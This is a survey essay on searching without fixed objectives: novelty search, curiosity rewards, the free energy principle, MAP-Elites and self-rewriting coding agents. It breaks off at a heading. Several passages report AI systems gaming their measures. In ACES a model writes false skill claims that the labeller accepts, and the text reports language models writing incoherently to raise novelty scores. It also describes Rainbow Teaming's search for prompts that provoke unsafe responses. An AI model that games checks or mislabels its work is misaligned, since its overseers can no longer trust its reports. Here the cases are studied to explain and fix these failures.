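Stanley and Lehman turned these results into a broader argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, having already outlined it in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. Humans descend from flatworm-like animals, but someone breeding for human intelligence would have had no reason to choose a flatworm. The more ambitious the goal, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing the next step. Evolution, art, mathematics and technology have produced remarkable things without a single fixed goal for the whole process.

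Lehman and Stanley infer that people may have to choose between pushing a search towards a modest goal and letting it discover many interesting things, "none of which are anticipated a priori or even necessarily desired at all". If this is right, people who drop the target to get past deception also lose much of their ability to say what the search will produce.

They tested part of the argument on 360 randomly generated mazes, using evolved programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. But all the methods did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with a route of more than 80 steps. Random selection also got worse, even though it uses no score that could mislead it, so long mazes must also be difficult for other reasons. The statistical test showed that novelty search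 was better overall, but not that its advantage grew with difficulty, which would best support the argument about ambitious goals.

The definition of deception creates another difficulty. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time, so harder problems are more deceptive almost by definition. The more interesting claim is that the score leads the search the wrong way. The hard maze supports this claim for one score, but a problem can also be hard because the score gives no useful information or because the search is too short.

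They also cite a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready, which implies that no method can overcome deception on every problem. Averaged over all possible problems, novelty search does no better than any other search, so its advantage has to come from features of particular tasks, such as walls that make most novel behaviour useful.

The experiments compare novelty search with programs that can only keep whatever scores best now. A person trying to leave a maze can plan, so they will walk back from a dead end even though this takes them further from the exit. They may also explore new corridors to find the way out. Their goal stays fixed throughout. The maze results are therefore evidence against greedily following a measure of closeness to a distant goal, and much weaker evidence against having the goal. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than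 searching for an objective.

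## Curiosity and surprise as the only drive

Novelty search measures newness against an archive of earlier results. An agent that learns from experience doesn't need an archive, because it can treat whatever it fails to predict as new. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this idea to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed almost the opposite, that living things act to avoid surprise. Neither drive is defined in terms of a task, so either might seem to produce useful behaviour without anyone having to specify it.

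### Rewarding prediction errors

A curious agent includes a predictor, a neural network that takes the agent's current observation and its chosen action and predicts the next observation. After each action, the program compares the prediction with what happened. The predictor learns from the error, and the agent receives the error as its reward, so training makes the actions that led to large errors more frequent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

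r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action, f is the prediction, and φ is a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. Once the agent has learned to predict an event, it gets almost no reward for that event and has to find something else.

This formula is a stated objective, although it doesn't refer to any game. The choice of φ matters in much the same way as the choice of behaviour descriptor in novelty search. Comparing raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. Untrained networks with random weights worked surprisingly well, as did networks trained to infer the agent's action from two successive images. This training tends to preserve information about the things an agent can control.

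The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari video games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. In the games, the researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents, not to train them. Because a reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score in some games, they also hid the signal that a game had ended, so dying only returned the agent to the start.

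Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with the learned version of φ, and in 70% with the random version. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent training on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that the software running the game broke down.

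Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, helps explain these results. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent scores points as a by-product of seeking prediction errors. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which is already easy to predict, so the agent learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games to lead players to new things, so seeking novelty also raises the score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play, either because novelty and the score didn't coincide or because it explored poorly. The game designers had supplied much of the direction that the reward lacked, as the walls did for novelty search in the maze.

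Rewarding an agent for finding unfamiliar things can also lead it into danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes an agent that was rewarded for novelty and for points in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The paper's suggested explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they are rare in the agent's experience and stay novel for longer.

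### The noisy television

A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching television static, because its predictor can't learn what the next picture will be and the error never falls.

Burda and colleagues built this situation in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. With that reward alone, no agent found the goal, but agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Because these agents also had a reward for the goal, the experiment measures how far the television distracted them from a task.

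Bhaskara and Wang tested curiosity without a task. Their agents moved around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, each cell always showed the same pattern, and in the other half, the pattern was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the predictor's average error on the half it could learn.

| What earned a reward | Average error on the learnable half |
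|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Cells with few earlier visits | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A predictor that output "halfway between black and white" for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so the agents rewarded for prediction error ended up with a predictor no better than this. Within a few thousand steps, they were spending all their time in the random half. Random movement does well in this experiment because nothing blocks the way to the learnable cells, but it is still striking that three common kinds of curiosity did worse than no reward.

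Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the exact reason. For an ideal predictor,

expected surprise = information gained about the environment + remaining randomness,

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Suppose a sealed box contains either a red or a blue ball, with equal probability. Looking inside for the first time gives one bit of surprise, all of it information about the box, and looking again gives none. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair also gives one bit, but it gives another bit on every later toss and never any information. A television showing static is like the coin.

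### Attempts to remove the noise

Most proposed fixes try to reward only the information. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the predictor has learned all it can, and subtract that estimate from the reward. Estimating the remaining error is easier than predicting the pixels, because the second network only has to learn how predictable a cell is. Its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps.

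Another approach rewards learning progress, the amount by which the predictor improves. In the grid, rewarding the drop in error after a single learning step did worse than random movement, because one noisy sample is a poor measure of improvement. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate the average error of the previous version of the predictor, and reward the difference between that and the current error. They tested this on a simulated car in a valley, adding a control that froze the car and filled its observations with random numbers. They measured how many combinations of position and speed each agent visited.

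| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with learned features | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91% | 61% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

Learning progress held up best with noise, but without noise it explored less than the others. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a different method whose agent visited every cell of a large grid despite a noisy region. These results in small environments are encouraging, but Hou and colleagues still describe the general problem as open.

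Large sequence models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their connections, so measuring learning progress in them would take much less computation. But Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals the information gained in every environment. When the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses which of several independent experiments to run, one of their rewards approaches the true information gain as the series of actions gets longer.

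Even a perfect measure of information wouldn't determine which information is worth having. An agent in a library could earn as much reward by memorising the barcode on every book as by reading the books. Barcodes are perfectly learnable, so none of these fixes would discourage the agent from memorising them.

### Curiosity in language models

Researchers have recently given curiosity rewards to language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for surprising ones. The bonus is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to its own words, so unusual reasoning gets a larger bonus than familiar reasoning. The method improved results by about 3 percentage points on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the main reward, because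 otherwise the model might learn to produce improbable answers of poor quality. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, also notes that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently, which is a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that such bonuses measure how varied a model's output is, which may be unrelated to what the model knows about the world. They would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they act, choose actions by how much improvement they expect, and retain what they learn. They cite the example of WorldLLM, which writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them after each round of observations. In that system,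 rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate.

For curiosity to be open-ended, Amayuelas and colleagues also require the agent to decide for itself what to investigate. They know of no system that fully meets both this condition and the others. WorldLLM's hypotheses, for example, are about features of the environment that people chose beforehand.

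### The free energy principle

Friston's proposal starts from the fact that organisms survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish is nearly always in water, so the sensation of being on land is improbable for it and therefore has high surprise. Surprise here is a technical term, defined as −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of the sensation o under the fish's model of the world. The average of surprise over time is entropy, a measure of disorder, so *Waking and dreaming consciousness* presents avoiding surprise as the way living things resist a natural tendency to disorder.

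An organism usually can't calculate p(o), because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible cause of the sensation. Friston proposes that it reduces another quantity, variational free energy, which *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* distinguishes from the free energy of thermodynamics. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula, from which the central inequality follows:

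F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o).

Here s stands for the hidden causes of the sensation, q(s) for the organism's current beliefs about them, and p(s|o) for the beliefs it should have, given the sensation. D measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

On Friston's account, an animal can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or its sensations, which is action. Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Its model puts the chance that a predator is nearby at 10%, and the probability of a rustle at 0.8 if one is and 0.2 if not. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. If the animal believes that the chance of a predator is 50%, its free energy is 1.43. Revising this belief to the correct 31% lowers free energy to 1.35, and no belief can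 lower it further. But the animal can also move somewhere quiet, because silence has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30.

Friston later extended the principle far beyond animals. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) states that any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state can be construed as performing a simple kind of Bayesian inference, which means updating beliefs from evidence. A nonequilibrium steady state is a stable pattern that depends on a flow of energy, as a candle flame does. According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), the system also needs a Markov blanket, a boundary that statistically separates its internal states from the outside world. An animal's blanket might consist of its senses and muscles.

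The mathematics behind this claim is disputed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, give a counterexample to an early version of the central result and show that key steps need unstated assumptions. They don't think this rules out the general idea, and the reply in *Some interesting observations* treats their paper as a criticism of early formulations. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that the assumptions hold only approximately for real systems. For instance, X-rays and gravity affect neurons without passing through the senses.

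### The dark room

The idea that organisms avoid surprise doesn't easily explain why they don't find an empty, dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes from the limited appeal of such a life that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise.

Friston's supporters reply that surprise depends on the organism's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes sensations that don't change from sensations that are probable under the organism's expectations. Animals have evolved to expect certain things, such as being fed and hydrated, so hunger and thirst would soon surprise a person locked in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect to be in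 the dark.

This answers the objection, but the expectations now serve as an objective. The animal is now described as expecting to be fed rather than wanting food, and predicting what it will do still requires finding out what it expects. A related reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out a dark room would be acting on the same kind of optimism, since it too expects to end up in the states typical for it.

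Engineers who build agents to avoid surprise have to specify that objective themselves. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents with log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the current state estimated from the states seen so far in the episode. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears them, so a nearly empty board is the easiest state to keep predictable. The agent learned to play almost perfectly without a score. In another test, a simulated robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever more varied piles of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

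These results depend on worlds that become disorderly by themselves. Berseth and colleagues point out that an agent in a static world can reduce surprise trivially, as in the dark room problem. They also changed the agent's behaviour by changing its expectations. When they started its record of past states with a picture of a checkerboard, it arranged the Tetris blocks into something closer to a checkerboard. They suggest that designers could set tasks by choosing what an agent observes, without writing a reward for each task. The choice of observations or starting states would then be the specification, and it could be wrong in the same ways as a reward can.

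Language models can have a version of the dark-room problem when they are rewarded for confidence in their own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. In one method, a model answers a mathematics problem several times and earns a reward whenever it gives its most common answer. On about 17,000 problems, this at first worked as well as training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy per word produced repetition. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem.

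He and colleagues explain this by showing that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours. When they trained it on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more consistently did. How soon a model collapsed depended mainly on how well its initial confidence matched the correct answers. A reward for avoiding surprise can therefore be useful when the model's expectations are already good, but it doesn't correct bad ones.

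### Whether free energy is an objective

As a general principle, free energy does badly on the stricter test for an as-if objective, because an observer can't name the quantity in advance without saying what the organism expects. If the observer infers those expectations from the organism's habits, whatever it usually does has low surprise by definition. The principle fits a human who leaves the dark room and a bat that stays, but it would also fit a species of human that stayed. This is close to the triviality problem. Recovery from disturbances doesn't help decide the matter either, because the argument already assumes that the system has a steady state.

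Supporters see the free energy principle's wide scope as a strength. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends it against the charge that some interesting systems lack Markov blankets, citing work in which the probability of finding one approaches 1 as systems gain variables. But if nearly every large system qualifies, an observer learns very little about a particular system from the fact that it minimizes free energy. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* describes an organism's "goal" as keeping the process going, which comes close to saying that the organism persists.

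A specific model can pass the test. If a biologist specifies beforehand which body temperatures a lizard expects and how it can change them, the model predicts when the lizard will move into the sun, and the prediction can fail. The expected temperatures are then the as-if objective. The biologist has to discover them by studying lizards, since the free energy principle doesn't supply them.

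## Quality-diversity algorithms: filling an archive of varied solutions

Novelty search and curiosity can both find unusual behaviour, but neither rewards improving it once it is familiar. Quality-diversity algorithms bring back a performance score to reward that improvement. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes their aim as a collection of solutions that is as varied as possible, with each one performing as well as possible for its kind.

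A single score is a poor way to compare different kinds of solution. Lehman and Stanley likened it to making butterflies and bacteria compete on speed with bears and badgers. In 2011 they proposed rewarding novelty while letting each candidate compete only with candidates that behave similarly.

### How MAP-Elites works

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) turned this idea into a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a score and a few behaviour descriptors, then divides each descriptor's range into intervals to form a grid. The archive holds at most one solution per grid cell.

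1. The program generates some random solutions, measures their scores and descriptors, and puts each in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks a stored solution at random and makes a randomly altered copy.
3. It measures the copy's score and descriptors to find which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, or the copy scores higher than the occupant, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
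5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the designer's time or computing budget runs out.

Suppose the solutions are robot designs scored by speed. The grid has six cells, one for each combination of three heights and two weights. The archive starts with a short, light robot that moves at 0.6 metres per second and a tall, heavy one that moves at 0.2.

| Step | Parent | Child | Result | Cells filled | Total of scores |
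|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Tall, heavy (0.2) | Medium, heavy (0.1) | Fills an empty cell | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Short, light (0.6) | Short, light (0.5) | Discarded | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Medium, heavy (0.1) | Tall, heavy (0.3) | Replaces the robot at 0.2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Medium, heavy (0.1) | Medium, light (0.7) | Fills an empty cell | 4 | 1.7 |

The slowest robot in the archive became the parent of the fastest. A search that kept only the two fastest robots would have discarded that parent at step 1.

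Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". With the same number of trials, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found a better single network, although the ordinary algorithm was designed only to find one. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four stored networks and found that the lineages often passed through many parts of the grid. They described these results as preliminary.

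The total in the last column is a good as-if objective. The algorithm never calculates it, but it can't fall if scores are never negative and each solution's measurements stay the same. This is because every change either fills an empty cell or replaces an occupant with a better one. If someone emptied part of the archive, the search would start refilling it. Mean fitness in a natural population is a less dependable as-if objective because one type's success can change the fitness of the others, as the defectors' did, whereas a robot's speed doesn't depend on which other robots are in the archive.

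### What the designer still specifies

The designer has to choose the score, the descriptors and the size of the cells. With a coarse grid, the algorithm discards solutions that differ in useful ways, while a fine grid can be too large to fill. Ten intervals on each of six descriptors makes a million cells. The algorithm also weights every part of the grid equally, so it puts as much search into distinctions nobody cares about as into useful ones.

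MAP-Elites lets the designer put off some difficult decisions. In earlier work, Clune and others evolved soft robots and wanted to see designs that used a stiff, bone-like material. They tried many settings and environments, but the evolved robots rarely used it. Rewarding bone might have produced too much of it, and they didn't know how much to encourage. If the amount of bone is a descriptor instead, MAP-Elites looks for the best robot at each level, and a person can choose among them afterwards.

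Choosing descriptors can still be hard. *Quality Diversity* points out that some descriptors lead towards good solutions and others don't. Stopping places work well as descriptors in a maze, but changing a robot's number of legs doesn't make it walk better. If a problem is deceptive enough, an unhelpful descriptor can keep the search from finding the best solutions. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of score, descriptors and test of success the main difficulty in designing such a search. This choice normally needs an expert, so the paper proposes a method that samples many scores and descriptors instead.

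### A walking robot that recovers from damage

The best-known use of MAP-Elites is in Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined how it walked. The score was walking speed, and the six descriptors were the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Each descriptor could take five values from 0 to 1, so the grid had 15,625 (5⁶) cells. After 40 million trials in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer, the archive contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

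Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot without giving it any information about the damage. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and updated the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped when a tested gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation (median, m/s) |
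|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials. A standard learning method that searched the 36 numbers without the archive found no working gait. Results were similar with other descriptors, including six drawn at random from a list of 63, so the exact choice of descriptor mattered less than it can in novelty search.

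The designers didn't have to list the ways a leg might break, because some of the thousands of different gaits hardly used the damaged leg. Such variety is an advantage when a designer can't foresee the conditions a system will face.

### Filling cells that seemed impossible

One cell in the grid was for gaits in which each of the six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team assumed nothing could fill it. MAP-Elites found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so any foot contact during the flip didn't count.

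The team described the robot's gait by measuring foot contact, which didn't cover the other ways a leg can push against the ground. The robot's walking on its elbows did no harm, and a robot with damaged feet might even need to walk that way.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the same kind of search got around a restriction. Researchers had used MAP-Elites to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box about. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open around it, and the arm could then carry the box to many places. A search that tries to fill every cell continues to explore outcomes its designers think are impossible, which a search for one good solution may never do.

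### Language models as judges

Physics simulators supplied the measurements in those experiments. For text and code, researchers often use a language model as the judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes two archives that filled with the wrong things as a result.

The first belonged to ACES, which Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*. ACES writes programming puzzles in Python. Its archive has 21,700 cells, each for a different combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion or geometry. In each round, the program picks a target cell at random and gives a language model three puzzles from the nearest filled cells as examples. The model writes new puzzles meant to require the target skills. A second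 model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the puzzle's score is 100 × (1 − success rate), so a puzzle solved five times scores 90. The program discards puzzles the second model never solves. A labelling model then lists the skills each remaining puzzle requires, and these determine its cell.

In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments that described simple code as requiring the target skills. The labelling model repeated these descriptions without checking them against the code. Most of the cells filled, so the archive looked varied when it wasn't.

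Pourcel and colleagues explain how false labels spread. A mislabelled puzzle landed in a rare cell, so ACES used it as an example unusually often, and later puzzles picked up its misleading description. ACES didn't retrain the model that wrote the puzzles. The false claims passed from one puzzle to the next through the examples, as a useful mutation passes from parent to offspring. This explanation doesn't require that the model intended to deceive anyone.

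Dharna and colleagues describe the fix as letting the labelling model now see only the code. In Pourcel and colleagues' version, a model writes the description in a separate step, without being told which skills the puzzle was meant to require. In both versions, the request can no longer influence the label.

The difficulty score held up better because it came from running the code. It still has a loophole. A puzzle that accepted any answer at random one time in 50 would seem solvable but extremely hard, with a score of about 98. Pourcel and colleagues looked for such puzzles but didn't observe any.

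In the second case, the score was at fault. Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to search for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, to help its developers find weaknesses. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the classifier wrongly rated safe responses to them as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared candidates, which Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, describes as more resilient. Dharna and colleagues give no figures for how much it helped.

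### Why diversity can be gamed

A program can reward only the differences it measures, so a diversity reward has the same weakness as a quality reward. MAP-Elites is especially vulnerable to descriptor errors because it keeps a solution mistakenly assigned to an empty cell, regardless of the solution's quality.

Errors in the score accumulate because the archive keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. Suppose a judge overrates one bad candidate in 100 by enough to beat any good one. After a cell has received 100 bad candidates, there is a 63% chance that the judge overrated at least one of them, and after 1,000 this is almost certain. An overrated candidate can then keep out every good solution that arrives later.

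Researchers who train language models to give more varied answers have run into similar problems. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked a model to recommend cities to visit. When they rewarded the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, two cities dominated the recommendations. Repeating two cities that are far apart in meaning can score higher than naming four different cities that are closer in meaning. If four answers are split evenly between two cities at a distance of 1, four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the other two have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.67. Four different cities, each 0.6 from the others, average 0.6.

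Chen and colleagues did better by representing each answer as a vector and rewarding the volume that the vectors span. If two vectors point the same way, the volume is zero, however far apart the others are. This removes one loophole, but the reward still depends on the model that turns answers into vectors.

Long or irrelevant answers can also count as varied. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, made a model's answers much longer and its test results much worse. A penalty for length stopped the growth, but the results were still poor. Rewarding diversity only among correct answers worked much better. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly rewards diversity only in answers above a quality threshold, and it penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

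*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) addresses a problem closely related to the ACES problem. Its model names the strategy it is using to solve an optimization problem and receives a bonus for correct solutions that use uncommon strategies. Since the model could get the bonus by changing only the name, simple rules first check that the name matches the content of the answer.

These fixes work by lengthening the written specification. The designer now has to define quality and difference, and rule out trivial ways of being different.

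### Whether many solutions limit the damage

Keeping many solutions protects against failures that affect only some of them. If a robot loses a leg, the gaits that rely on it fail, but others still work. If a designer finds that one solution is unsafe, the archive may contain another that does the same job.

An archive of varied solutions offers much less protection when every cell relies on the same faulty judge. In ACES and Rainbow Teaming, a trick that got past the judge in one cell could spread to others, because the search makes new candidates out of old ones. The solutions would then differ according to the archive's labels but share a flaw that the labels didn't record. A full archive can make that flaw harder to notice, since filled cells look like success.

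The six-legged robot also measured speed in a way the search couldn't influence. It treated the simulated speeds as rough predictions and timed each gait on real ground before settling on one, so a gait that exploited a bug in the simulator would have done badly and the robot would have tried another. Variety is most useful when someone can test the stored solutions independently. Such tests are easy for walking speed but much harder for properties like harmlessness, especially if a person has to look for one dangerous solution among thousands.

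### Learning the descriptors

If hand-made descriptors are a weak point, a program might learn descriptors instead. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) builds its behaviour space without prior knowledge of the task. It follows an earlier method, AURORA, in which a neural network learns the descriptors from the solutions.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes a robot's controller by how often it visits each combination of situation and action. It converts each controller's frequencies into a long list of numbers, finds the few directions in which the controllers differ most, and uses those as descriptors. It gives better controllers more weight when finding these directions, and updates the descriptors as the archive grows.

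To compare methods, they put each one's solutions into a grid with hand-made descriptors and added up the scores. The figures are averages of three runs, in tens of thousands:

| Simulated robot | AutoQD | Search with the hand-made descriptors | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361 | 183 | 5.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
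| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

AutoQD's win on the hand-made grid is surprising because the search in the middle column optimized directly for filling that grid. AutoQD's solutions for BipedalWalker were also the most robust when Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the ground's friction or the robot's mass.

On other measures, AutoQD's results were more mixed. For HalfCheetah, it collected many gaits that slid forwards using small joint movements. These gaits counted as varied but were slow. For Walker2d, it gave too much weight to the feet and missed gaits in which the robot lifted its legs fully. Designers also still choose how many descriptors to learn and how different two actions must be before the difference counts.

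Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, object that methods like AURORA select whatever varies most among the current solutions, which may not be what people find interesting. Their method shows a person three items and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. It then learns descriptors that put similar items close together, and asks again as the search finds new solutions. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach and reports descriptors much closer to what people want than those learned from data alone.

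In a test with a robot arm, Ding and colleagues simulated the human answers using the true positions of the arm's tip. Their method scored 72.5 out of 100 when every solution the search found was counted, close to the 74.8 for a search that used the true positions as descriptors and well above AURORA's best result of 53.0. The score fell to 56.4 when only the final archive was counted, because the search with learned descriptors discarded some solutions that the true descriptors would have kept.

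They also used the method to generate images from written prompts. In a blind comparison with ordinary output from the same image generator, 58% of users preferred the method's images and 32% preferred the ordinary ones. Two-thirds thought the method's images were more varied.

As on Picbreeder, people's judgements replace a written objective. Because people's time is limited, the image experiment used a model trained on human judgements instead of asking people directly. In the robot-arm test, Ding and colleagues found that results depended closely on how accurately the learned descriptors predicted the judgements. A model trained on human judgements is likely to be least accurate on images unlike its training images, and a search for variety will tend to produce such images.

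## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, and groups that copy each other

The archives in the last section held robot gaits, puzzles and pictures, and a separate program changed them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead filled an archive with coding agents, each of which could edit its own code to produce a new agent.

The name Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the DGM tests each change instead. Each of its agents is a language model plus ordinary code that contains the prompts, the tools and the order of steps. The agents can rewrite that code but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole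 files.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, including the results of tests the parent couldn't see, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
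5. If the child works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low.

If a parent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of being picked is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor is larger for agents with higher scores, and the second is larger for agents with fewer children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

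Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unchanged | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
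| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. These improvements still helped when Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, which fits Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones.

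### Where the improvement came from

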